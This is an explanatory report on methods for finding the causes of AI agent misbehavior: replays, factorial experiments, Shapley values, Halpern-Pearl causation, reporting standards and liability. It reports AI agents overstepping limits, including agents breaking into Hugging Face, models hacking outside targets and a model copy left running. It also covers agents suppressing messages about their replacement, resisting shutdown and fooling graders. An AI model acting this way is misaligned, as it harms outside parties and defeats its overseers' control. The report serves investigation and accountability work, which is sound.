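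In a blog post, Karvonen and colleagues give several reasons why this result may not apply to complex misbehavior. Most of CHIVE's cases are simple, such as a coding mistake. A model that writes code to fool a grader may have clearer internal representations of what it is doing. Investigators also often want to know what a model believed, and they may focus on cases where a tool's output is unusually specific. The same kinds of tools have previously helped auditors find hidden behaviors that researchers had deliberately trained into models.

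Still, the researchers don't find it encouraging that the tools failed on simple cases. They also note that claims about belief often imply a prediction. For example, hearing that a model considered a forbidden shortcut legitimate is reassuring only if the model would not have taken the shortcut otherwise. The researchers recommend treating causal claims based on the tools as "only suggestive evidence" until the tools improve. Most of these researchers work at Anthropic, which uses such tools in its own safety reports, so they had little incentive to play down the tools' value.

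Karvonen and colleagues also used CHIVE's results to train Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B to predict how edits would change their own behavior. Both improved substantially on new cases, to within 0.03 AUROC of what Opus 4.8 achieved by reading the same transcripts. They also improved on questions with planted hints, such as a professor's supposed opinion, though the training had included no such questions.

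This doesn't show that the models learned to observe their own workings. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same data about one of them, the model predicting its own behavior did no better than the other. Belinda Li and colleagues had found an advantage for self-prediction with the same two models in the narrower hint setting, so the question remains open. When models were trained to explain their behavior in their own words, the explanations helped weak models make predictions but misled strong ones with confident details that were often wrong.

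### Choosing what to replay

An investigator can use these sources to decide which edits to try first. In the CHIVE tests, NLA output contained at least one supporting clue for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. If one in ten suspected causes is real, finding such a clue raises the probability that a given suspected cause is real from 10% to about 15%. That increase may justify testing the cause earlier, but it doesn't justify reporting it as the cause of the behavior.

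Plausible causes are also easy to find without a tool. Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases in which an NLA had helped explain a strange behavior, and gave older Claude models only a description of the behavior. In every case, the models named the published cause in their first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts.

Anthropic says that in practice it trusts the chain of thought and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. It is less certain about replays, which are sensitive to the details of an edit. That sensitivity is a good reason to try several versions of an edit, but the agent's explanation still doesn't replace testing.

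In Anthropic's own incidents, two models' explanations seemed plausible from the transcripts, but only one clearly predicted the model's behavior. Opus 4.7 said in 89% of its answers that its target was a real company, and usually said that it had authorization. This correctly predicted that only signs of missing permission would deter it. Mythos 5's reasoning suggested that signs of a real target would stop it, but ordinary signs had no clear effect on its actions.

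Suppose the bird-database agent reasons in its chain of thought that the article is a public service because the forum page shows that the volunteer fakes records. When paused, however, it says that it wanted its own record accepted. An investigator can test the first explanation by removing the accusation from the forum page, and the second by separately marking the record as accepted, writing down the expected result before each test. If the agent attacks the volunteer just as often without the accusation, the investigator should read its reasoning in the new runs. If it now gives a different justification for the same article, that would suggest that something else is driving the attacks.

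## Dividing the effect when several causes work together

Tests of an agent's weights, instructions and surroundings often show that several of them affected its behavior. When causes work together, their separate effects don't add up to the total effect, so a split such as "60% model, 40% prompt" usually has no unique meaning.

Suppose an investigator replays the bird-database agent's run with different combinations of three components switched on or off: the agent's model (M), its combative persona file (P) and a peer agent's message suggesting that it expose the volunteer (R). When a component is off, a reference model, a neutral persona or a neutral message takes its place.

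| Components present | Rate of accusations |
|---|---|
| None | 0.01 |
| M | 0.03 |
| P | 0.02 |
| R | 0.02 |
| M and P | 0.20 |
| M and R | 0.10 |
| P and R | 0.05 |
| M, P and R | 0.60 |

Together, the three components raise the rate by 0.59. Removing the model from the full set lowers the rate by 0.55, removing the persona lowers it by 0.50, and removing the message lowers it by 0.40. These falls sum to 1.45, far more than the total rise. Adding a single component when none are present raises the rate by only 0.02 for the model, 0.01 for the persona and 0.01 for the message. So the model accounts for 93% of the total rise when measured by removing it and 3% when measured by adding it alone.

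Both comparisons answer practical questions, and neither requires a percentage share. An operator considering replacing the model and keeping everything else needs the 0.55 figure, while someone who wants to use the same model with a neutral persona and no peers needs the 0.02 figure.

The figures disagree because of interactions, the parts of an effect that appear only when two or more causes are present together. Writing $v$ for the rate, the interaction between the model and the persona is:

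$$I_{MP}=v(MP)-v(M)-v(P)+v(\varnothing)=0.20-0.03-0.02+0.01=0.16$$

The same calculation gives 0.06 for the model and the message, and 0.02 for the persona and the message. The separate effects and these pairs account for 0.28 of the rise. The remaining 0.31 appears only when all three components are present. No experiment can show which component it belongs to, so anyone who wants shares that sum to 100% needs a rule for dividing it.

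### Shapley values

The best-known rule comes from game theory. The Shapley value of a component is the average amount it adds to the rate, over every order in which the investigator could switch the components on:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ components, and $S$ is the set already switched on when component $i$ joins. Three components have six possible orders. The model comes first in two of them, adding 0.02, and last in two, adding 0.55. In one order it follows only the persona and adds 0.18, and in one it follows only the message and adds 0.08. The three values are:

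$$\phi_M=\tfrac13(0.02)+\tfrac16(0.18)+\tfrac16(0.08)+\tfrac13(0.55)=0.233$$

$$\phi_P=\tfrac13(0.01)+\tfrac16(0.17)+\tfrac16(0.03)+\tfrac13(0.50)=0.203$$

$$\phi_R=\tfrac13(0.01)+\tfrac16(0.07)+\tfrac16(0.03)+\tfrac13(0.40)=0.153$$

They sum to 0.59, so the model gets 40% of the rise, the persona 34% and the message 26%.

Averaging over the orders splits each interaction equally among the components involved. The model gets its own 0.02, half of 0.16, half of 0.06 and a third of 0.31, which again comes to 0.233. Tang and colleagues, who use Shapley values to explain extreme events in groups of agents, list four conditions that only this rule meets. The shares must sum to the total, interchangeable contributors must get equal shares, a contributor that never changes anything must get nothing, and when two outcomes are added together, each contributor's share must equal the sum of its shares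 for the separate outcomes. Nothing in the agent makes an equal split more accurate than another split, although these conditions are sensible for business partners dividing a profit.

The rule also gives every order equal weight, although the components arrived in only one order. If the operator chose the model, then wrote the persona, and the peer's message came last, adding the components in that order gives the model 0.02, the persona 0.17 and the message 0.40. The message then gets 68% of the rise instead of 26%. This split is also consistent with the data, though it isn't better, since it favors whatever happened last.

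### A different reference model

The shares also depend on what "off" means. Suppose the investigator repeats the experiment with a second reference model that is more easily provoked. It makes accusations at a rate of 0.02 by itself, 0.15 with the persona, 0.08 with the message and 0.50 with both. The rates for the agent's own model stay the same. Its Shapley value is now:

$$\phi_M=\tfrac13(0.01)+\tfrac16(0.05)+\tfrac16(0.02)+\tfrac13(0.10)=0.048$$

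The model's share of the rise falls from 40% to 8%, and the persona's share grows from 34% to 53%, although nothing about the agent has changed. The result could also depend on whether the reference persona is an empty file, a polite persona or the scaffold's default. As with any model swap, a share means little unless the investigator names the reference.

### Factorial designs

An experiment that covers all eight combinations is called a full factorial design. It uses replays efficiently because each one helps estimate the effect of every component. Removing one component at a time from the full set takes only four combinations, but it can't show which components depend on each other.

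Estimating the interaction between two components as precisely as the average effect of one takes about four times as many replays, if the rates in all the combinations are similar. With 30 replays of each combination in the example (240 in all), the 95% interval for the model's Shapley value would be about 0.16 to 0.31, but the interval for the three-way interaction would be 0.03 to 0.59, which is too wide to be much use. The investigator also couldn't tell whether the model or the persona had the larger Shapley value. Even with 200 replays of each combination, the interval for the difference between the two values would only just exclude zero.

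Each extra component doubles the number of combinations, so a prompt with 20 lines has more than a million. A fractional factorial design tests only a selected subset, which requires assuming that some interactions are negligible. Suppose the investigator tests only M alone, P alone, R alone and all three together. The usual estimate of the model's average effect is then half of $0.03+0.60-0.02-0.02$, or 0.295. The full design gives 0.208. The estimates differ because the smaller design can't separate the model's effect from the interaction between the persona and the message, so its estimate includes both.

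An investigator can also save effort by deleting whole sections of a prompt and subdividing only those that matter. Li, Lee and colleagues used the same approach in *Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap* to calculate Shapley values for the steps of a video game. An agent playing Pong had scored 15 instead of 21 after the screen went black at 15 of about 1,750 steps, and they found that two of the blackouts had caused the lower score. The approach assumes that only a few parts matter and that their effects don't cancel out. If one line encourages attacks and the next discourages them, a section containing both may look harmless.

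### AISI's study of environmental factors

In April 2026, AISI published a much larger experiment, which varied 12 factors at once (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026, *Propensity Inference*). It tested 23 models in 11 simulated workplaces, each of which gave the model a chance to do something people would disapprove of. For example, an assistant that sorts messages for a chief executive could suppress one recommending that the company stop using the AI.

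The researchers called six of the factors strategic because these factors affect how much a model pursuing its own goals would gain or risk by misbehaving. They chose the other six for comparison.

| Strategic factors | Non-strategic factors |
|---|---|
| Whether the prompt gives the AI a goal | Instructions about avoiding unwanted actions |
| Whether the AI's goal conflicts with people's | Instructions to act independently or consult people |
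| Whether the AI faces replacement or restriction | Instructions on how to reason |
| Whether a person will review its actions | Amount of irrelevant material |
| Whether misbehaving would achieve anything | Date of the scenario |
| Whether its reasoning is private | Name of the tag that marks its reasoning |

Some factors had up to eight settings, which makes about 7.4 million combinations. The researchers therefore drew the settings at random, independently of one another, and collected 628,653 samples. They then fitted a logistic regression:

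$$P(\text{misbehavior})=\frac{1}{1+\exp\bigl(-b-c_1(F_1)-\dots-c_{12}(F_{12})\bigr)}$$

Here $b$ sets the baseline for a particular model and environment, and $c_i(F_i)$ is how much the chosen setting of factor $i$ adds to the log odds. An event with probability $p$ has odds of $p/(1-p)$. Doubling the odds raises a rate from 1% to about 2%, from 33% to 50%, or from 96% to 98%. Järviniemi and colleagues prefer this scale because a rise from 1% to 5% seems to them much bigger than one from 50% to 54%.

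The largest effects came from giving the AI a goal, creating a goal conflict, telling it to avoid actions people would disapprove of, and telling it to act independently or to consult people. Adding a goal or a goal conflict multiplied the odds of misbehavior by roughly 1.5. In 92% of the cases where either clearly had an effect, it increased misbehavior. Whether misbehaving would achieve anything had little effect. This is some evidence that the models weren't carefully working toward an outcome, although the researchers note that they often conveyed this factor more subtly than the goals and threats.

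To compare the two groups of factors, Järviniemi and colleagues used a Shapley value with two contributors. If $A$, $B$ and $C$ are the improvements in the regression's fit from adding the strategic factors, the non-strategic factors and both groups, the strategic share is:

$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{A+(C-B)}{C}$$

This averages what the strategic factors explain by themselves and what they add to the other factors. The result was slightly over half on average, and between 30% and 70% for most models.

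That result depends heavily on the study's design. AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, a blog post about the study, acknowledges that a different choice of factors might have produced a different split. The split also depends on how often each setting appears. The prompt included a goal in 89% of samples, and a factor that rarely changes can't explain much of the variation. The researchers say there is no canonical way to choose these frequencies, since even making all settings equally frequent depends on which settings they included.

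Some of the misbehavior may also have been harmless. In one environment, a user asked the assistant to send an email opposing a purchase of computer chips, and the researchers counted not sending it as misbehavior. The Claude 4.5 models almost always sent the email when there was no goal conflict, but often asked the user for clarification first when there was one. After the researchers excluded this and three other ambiguous environments, the effects of goals and goal conflicts shrank greatly in the more capable half of the models. The blog post says the results support the view that earlier examples of misbehavior partly reflect genuine misalignment. The paper more cautiously says it provides no direct evidence on such questions, which seems right.

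The regression has no interaction terms, so it assumes that each factor multiplies the odds by the same amount whatever the values of the other factors. The researchers briefly tested whether the effect of an action's usefulness depended on three other factors and found nothing significant. They expected interactions to be smaller than the main effects and harder to measure.

Interactions can look smaller on the log-odds scale. In the bird-database example, the three-way interaction makes up 53% of the rise in the rate but only 5% of the rise in the log odds. Ignoring the interactions would still be a serious mistake, because adding up the three separate effects on the log-odds scale predicts a rate of 11% when all the components are present, while the actual rate is 60%.

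The study's results suggest that interactions matter. Irrelevant material made Anthropic's models misbehave more and Meta's models misbehave less, so its effect depends on the weights. In a few cases, the researchers resampled the same settings 30 times to estimate the most variation that any formula could explain. A regression with extra factors explained about half of that explainable variation on average. Some of the rest may come from interactions, and some from details that the regression left out.

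Järviniemi and colleagues also warn about a problem that affects incident investigations. Their models rarely misbehaved at first, so they adjusted the environments until misbehavior appeared. If researchers adjust a scenario containing a threat until a model misbehaves, then remove the threat, the rate of misbehavior will probably fall even if threats have no general effect on the model. Järviniemi's team reduced this problem by testing each adjustment on random combinations of factors. An investigator can't do that with an incident, because its combination of factors came under investigation for leading to an attack. Almost any change to that combination may lower the rate of attacks, so the investigator should test a suspected cause in other combinations before concluding that it generally encourages them.

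### When either cause would have been enough

Shapley values divide a rate among causes, but the volunteer may want to know what caused the one article about her. Under the usual legal test, the persona file counts as a cause only if the article would not have appeared without it. If the persona file and the peer's message would each have been enough to produce the article, the test wrongly implies that neither was a cause.

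Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed an account of actual causation, meaning the causation of particular events, that handles such cases. It describes an event with variables and with equations for how they depend on each other. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, compares three versions. In the newest, $X$ is a cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

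1. $X$ and the outcome both happened.
2. Some change to $X$ would have prevented the outcome, if we hold a suitable set of other variables at the values they actually had.
3. No smaller part of $X$ meets the first two conditions.

Halpern's example is a forest fire, with lightning and an arsonist's match as the possible causes. If the fire needed both, each is a cause. If either was enough, changing just one doesn't prevent the fire, so the cause is the two together, and each is only part of it. The two older versions of the definition call each one a cause in this second case, because they let us suppose that the other didn't happen. The bird-database agent's persona and message have the same structure as the match and the lightning.

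When two messages could each have caused an action, timing can show which one did. Suppose two peers send the same suggestion, and the agent publishes the article after reading the first message but before opening the second. The second message is a backup, like a second gunman who would have fired if the first had not. If we hold fixed the fact that the agent didn't act on the second message, removing the first would have prevented publication, so the first message is a cause and the second isn't. This analysis needs a variable for which message the agent acted on, so the investigator needs a trace that shows when each message entered the context.

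The equations also assume that the circumstances, including the agent's random draws, fully determine the outcome. Ordinary replays don't preserve those draws, so an investigator can usually give only a probability that the persona was a cause.

### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, extend the account to measure how close a cause came to being decisive. If $k$ is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on $X$, then:

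$$\text{degree of responsibility}=\frac{1}{k+1}$$

Something that isn't a cause has a degree of responsibility of zero. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote could decide the result, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six winning voters has a degree of responsibility of 1. If eleven peer agents all urged the bird-database agent to publish, and it did whatever the majority suggested, each peer's degree of responsibility would be 1/6.

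The persona and the message show how this measure differs from a Shapley value. The table treats the article as certain when enough causes are present and impossible otherwise.

| | Either cause is enough | Both causes are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Does removing one prevent the article? | No | Yes |
| Shapley value of each cause | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Degree of responsibility of each cause | 1/2 | 1 |

Shapley values don't distinguish the two cases, even though the cases need different repairs. Degrees of responsibility do, but they don't sum to 1, so it would be wrong to report them as shares.

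Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for their degree of responsibility. A voter who decides a 1–0 election and one who helps win 100–99 both have a degree of responsibility of 1, although the second might reasonably feel less responsible. They suggest that Shapley values could help separate such cases. They also define a degree of blame, which averages the degree of responsibility over the situations that a person thought possible before acting. If ten marksmen fire and only one has a live bullet, but none of them knows which, that marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have zero, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Likewise, an owner whose persona file was decisive may deserve little blame if they had no reason to expect an attack.

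Whether something counts as a cause can also depend on which alternatives are considered. Halpern describes two companies that dump 100 kg and 60 kg of pollutant into a river, killing the fish. If 80 kg was enough to kill them, the newest definition counts only the larger polluter as a cause. Under the older definitions, the smaller polluter is also a cause if the larger one could have dumped, say, 40 kg, but not if the larger one could only have dumped 100 kg or nothing.

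### What counts as normal

A definition of causation based only on equations can count too many things as causes. If the gardener who didn't water a plant caused its death, so did every neighbor who could have watered it. In another of Halpern's examples, a bodyguard puts an antidote into coffee that nobody has poisoned. The older definitions imply that the antidote caused the drinker to survive, because it would have mattered if an assassin had added poison. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) handles such cases by also considering what normally happens. Under the newest definition, the antidote is not a cause by itself, but we still need to consider what normally happens in a variant where the assassin adds poison only because the antidote is there.

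Two investigators could agree on every replay and still name different causes because they disagree about what is normal. *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2013) accepts that judgments about actual causes are partly subjective, but maintains that the causal model itself is objective. As *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) explains, experiments can test which things depend on which, while a separate ranking captures what people consider normal. This ranking can also order the causes of an event. A cause ranks higher if the alternative that reveals its effect is more normal.

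*Following the FAD* reports that norms noticeably affect which causes people name, and that purely structural accounts match their judgments poorly. This is evidence that the ranking describes how people talk about causes, but not that an investigator should adopt it. Nappo (2016), in *Causal Models and Default*, rejects some of the main arguments for adding such a ranking. Halpern shows that describing the mechanism in more detail can resolve some puzzles without appealing to normality, although someone still has to decide which details belong in the model.

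Suppose the bird-database agent would not have published its article if it had been given a neutral persona, or if a person had needed to approve its posts. Then the combative persona and the missing approval step are both causes. People will probably point to the missing step if most operators require approval, and to the persona if hardly any do. The replays would give the same rates either way, so an investigator can report those rates first and then state which norm led them to emphasize one cause.

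## Reporting the finding and judging who is responsible

The investigator in the bird-database experiment should report that deleting the accusation from the forum page lowered the rate of accusations from 60% to 20%, in 30 replays of each version starting just after the agent read the page. She should add that deleting unrelated text of the same length left the rate at 57%, and that she didn't test other models. If she wrote only "The forum page caused the attack", readers couldn't tell what she changed or how much confidence to have in the result. With the full details, an operator can decide whether filtering forum pages is worthwhile.

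### What to look for in a report

The table lists eight things to look for in any claim about what caused an agent's behavior. It applies them to the claim, from Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of its hacking incidents, that signs of a real system did not meaningfully change what Mythos 5 did.

| What to look for | Anthropic's claim about Mythos 5 |
|---|---|
| Exact claim | Making the evidence look more real did not change how often the model acted outside the exercise over the next five turns |
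| Reference condition | Unedited replays of the same run |
| Branch points | Actions 58 and 67 of about 1,880, with a reason for choosing each |
| Sample sizes | Percentages, without the number of replays |
| Controls | Edits that made the evidence look fake, but no neutral edit |
| Rival explanations tested | The momentum of the model's own earlier turns, but not the prompt's false statement about internet access |
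| Missing evidence | Anthropic could not check every grading decision by hand, and its simulated tool results may differ from real ones |
| Who chose the scope | Anthropic, which also trained the model and ran the exercise |

The missing sample sizes are the most serious gap, because "no clear difference" can mean that an edit had no effect or that there were too few replays to detect one. If the model misbehaves in about 45% of replays, then with 30 replays of each version, the margin of error on the difference between them is about 25 percentage points either way. With 300 of each, it falls to about 8 points. Anthropic has published the full transcript of this run, so other researchers can at least check its interpretation of what happened.

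Readers also need to know how the investigator found the incidents and chose which runs to study closely. In July, Anthropic used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The search missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, and Anthropic found a fourth incident only while assembling transcripts to share with METR. It has not yet studied that incident as deeply as the first three. Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four runs, and Anthropic looked most closely at the most aggressive one. That is a reasonable way to study an attack, but the rates from that run may not apply to the other three runs.

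Some evidence never reaches readers. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's report on the attack leaves out the prompt its researchers gave the agents. Wijk and colleagues describe the instructions in general terms, including a rule to use only one specified vulnerability, but outsiders can't examine the prompt line by line, as xAI did with Grok's after its extremist posts.

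*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends that developers and deployers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about an agent's tools, and make them available to investigators on request. It divides causes into system-related (such as dangerous training data), contextual (such as a planted instruction) and cognitive (such as misunderstanding a request). The cognitive category helps describe an error but doesn't identify a separate source, because a misunderstanding depends on the weights and the context.

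### What investigators need access to

| Access | What an investigator can establish | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Public traces | That an agent acted, and sometimes who ran it | Shambaugh's study of MJ Rathbun |
| Full transcripts | What the agent read, wrote and did | The independent investigation at OpenAI |
| The ability to run the model | Whether the behavior recurs when something changes | AISI's replays of Mythos 5 |
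| Training data and checkpoints | When the behavior appeared and what encouraged it | Anthropic's retraining of Mythos 5 from an earlier checkpoint |
| Staff and internal records | What the company knew and decided beforehand | Government inquiries into the attack on Hugging Face |

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, METR called for independent investigations with nearly all of this access. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions. METR wants outside researchers to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behavior. For the most thorough investigations, it suggests removing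 parts of the training data to measure their influence.

With this access, investigators could ask whether particular training runs had reinforced the behavior, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. METR acknowledged that such an investigation could take weeks or months, and suggested that narrower ones could establish basic facts sooner.

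The next day, METR agreed to a much narrower investigation at OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues could address seven questions. Six resembled ones METR had proposed. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the benchmark had contributed to the misbehavior. The agreement excluded how the behavior arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes.

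The question about the benchmark was fair, since its creators estimate that 30–40% of its targets can't be exploited in the intended way. But investigators who can examine the benchmark and not the agent's training are likely to find causes only in the benchmark.

The team's access to data also affected what it could find. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, then invited the investigators back twice. On the first two visits, they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. A sample chosen that way can't show how many agents stayed out of the attack. On the third visit, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the message board, and the investigators substantially revised their report.

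OpenAI could redact any non-public information. It let the investigators quote only thirty passages of the agents' raw reasoning, although their private report contained more than 100, and it removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model. The investigators say that, apart from the redactions they describe, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. METR took no payment but used free computing credits worth about $400,000. The investigators also acknowledge that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced some of their decisions about wording and redactions.

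Critics in online discussions objected that the team was too small, the period too short and the questions too narrow. They also complained that the investigators could not experiment on the main model and had relied on another model involved in the attack to read the transcripts. One argued that nobody should call the report independent when OpenAI could edit it and refuse access next time. The investigators' independence was clearly limited, but this mostly affects what the report leaves out. The report is good evidence that about 700 agents joined the attack, but it provides very little evidence about whether OpenAI's training made them likely to do so.

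Anthropic later agreed to broader terms for METR's investigation of Anthropic's own four incidents. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks, and Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as it needs. Anthropic didn't specify in its announcement whether METR can examine training data or publish without redactions. On November 23, METR's updates page listed no results from this investigation, although the page also omits METR's August report on OpenAI.

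METR's other work with Anthropic shows how much redaction can matter. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, report that Anthropic could have vetoed their review but removed nothing. Anthropic did redact most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it was protecting information that could help other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, so readers know that they can't fully check its conclusions. Similar redactions would make a report on an incident's causes much harder to judge, since readers need the edits, rates and sample sizes.

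### Whether to call agents "rogue" or "misaligned"

After the attack on Hugging Face, companies and officials often described the agents as "rogue" or "misaligned." In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue that these words hide human decisions. They prefer "AI model hazards," meaning conventional failures of technical and operational safeguards for which a company can be held accountable. In their view, investigators who begin by asking why a model misbehaved risk making the company's defense for it.

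Their main evidence is a 64-day timeline drawn from OpenAI's own disclosures:

- **May 26:** An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and instances of forbidden internet access, but did not shut anything down.
- **June 27:** A monitoring tool raised an alert about activity inside the research environment, and staff advised that the evaluation could continue.
- **July 5:** Another alert revealed that someone had gained administrator control of the shared package store.
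- **July 7:** OpenAI resumed the evaluations after making partial fixes. The attack on Hugging Face began within days.
- **July 29:** OpenAI found a last copy of the research model still running.

Nguyen and colleagues wrongly associate the 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages with the June message board. Wijk and colleagues found them on a board that began on July 8, after OpenAI had wiped the earlier one. The correction strengthens the case against OpenAI, because agents were using the package store to communicate again within about a day of the restart.

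Researchers also have good reason to study the model's behavior in its own right. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that a harmful action alone doesn't show that a model knowingly acted against its developer's intent, and that researchers who have investigated worrying behavior have mostly found benign explanations. Such research doesn't necessarily help the company. In the shutdown experiments, for example, it showed that conflicting instructions caused most of the resistance.

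Studying the model can also reveal a danger that better management at one company would not remove. Mythos 5 attacked outsiders both when Anthropic was running it and when AISI was. It also attempted attacks far more often than Opus 5 in the same simulated scenarios, so the way the test was managed is unlikely to explain the difference.

Human decisions are still part of the explanation when a behavior comes from the weights. For example, when Anthropic looked for the causes of Mythos 5's biased reasoning, it traced the problem to its own decision to leave certain alignment tasks out of training.

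An incident can have a cause in the weights and also involve a failure by the operator. For example, the bird-database agent might publish an attack in 60% of runs with its current model and 10% with a reference model, while a human reviewer would stop 95% of attacks before publication.

| | No reviewer | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Current model | 60% | 3% |
| Reference model | 10% | 0.5% |

Changing the model lowers the attack rate by 50 percentage points, and adding a reviewer lowers it by 57. The developer, who supplied the model, and the operator, who left out the reviewer, could each have prevented many of the attacks, so neither can use the other's failure as an excuse.

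"Rogue" is less useful than "misaligned" because it suggests that nobody was in charge. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to score well on a test OpenAI had given them, and OpenAI was able to shut them down. Calling an agent "misaligned" is at least a claim about its weights that experiments can test, although, like any such claim, it needs a stated model and reference condition. It is clearer to write that agents OpenAI was running without its usual safeguards broke into Hugging Face, and then to explain what the model and the company each contributed.

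### Why causing harm isn't the same as being liable for it

Nobody would hold the volunteer liable for the article about her, even though her decision to reject the record was also a cause of it. If she had accepted the record, the rate of attacks might have fallen from 60% to zero, a larger effect than any change to the persona or the forum page.

In a typical negligence case, a court also considers whether someone had a duty to take care, could have foreseen the harm and had enough control to prevent it. A developer with a Shapley value of 40% therefore shouldn't necessarily pay 40% of the damages. Someone whose actions had a small measured effect may bear most of the responsibility if they ignored a clear warning. The details vary between legal systems, and some laws impose liability without fault.

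Duty depends on the relationship between the parties. Removing the accusation from the forum page greatly reduces the rate of attacks in replays, but replays can't determine whether the forum's host had a legal obligation to check the page.

**Foreseeability** depends on what people knew, or should have known, before the harm. A rate measured afterward doesn't show that an owner should have expected an attack. OpenAI had more warning, and Forlini quotes its admission that "with the benefit of hindsight," some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. But by July 7, OpenAI knew that agents had reached the internet without permission and that its package store had been compromised, so further unauthorized activity was foreseeable without hindsight. Lawyers could still disagree about the narrower question of whether it should have foreseen an attack on an outside company.

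Control over an agent may belong to one organization or several. OpenAI trained and ran the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so it controlled the weights, the instructions and the network. In AISI's exercise, Anthropic had trained Mythos 5 and AISI had given it internet access. MJ Rathbun's operator couldn't retrain the models behind the agent, but could have required the agent to get approval before publishing anything.

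Anthropic calls a configuration error the "proximate cause" of its own incidents, and it calls the models' misaligned behavior a second failure. A proximate cause is ordinarily the nearest one, but in law it is a cause connected closely enough to the harm to justify liability. Anthropic's experiments can't establish whether a cause meets that legal standard. An outside partner had built the test environment, so a court might also have to examine what each company had agreed to check.

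Nguyen and colleagues advise government investigators to start with the decisions and conduct of the companies involved. The Federal Trade Commission, a Senate subcommittee and several state attorneys general are already examining the attack on Hugging Face. Starting with the companies makes sense for questions of duty, foreseeability and control, because answering them depends more on internal records than on replays.

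Investigators may still need experiments to show that a particular failure affected the outcome. AISI had not told its agents to leave outsiders alone, and in its replays an explicit prohibition stopped Mythos 5 most of the time. That result would be relevant if a court had to decide whether the missing instruction contributed to the harm.
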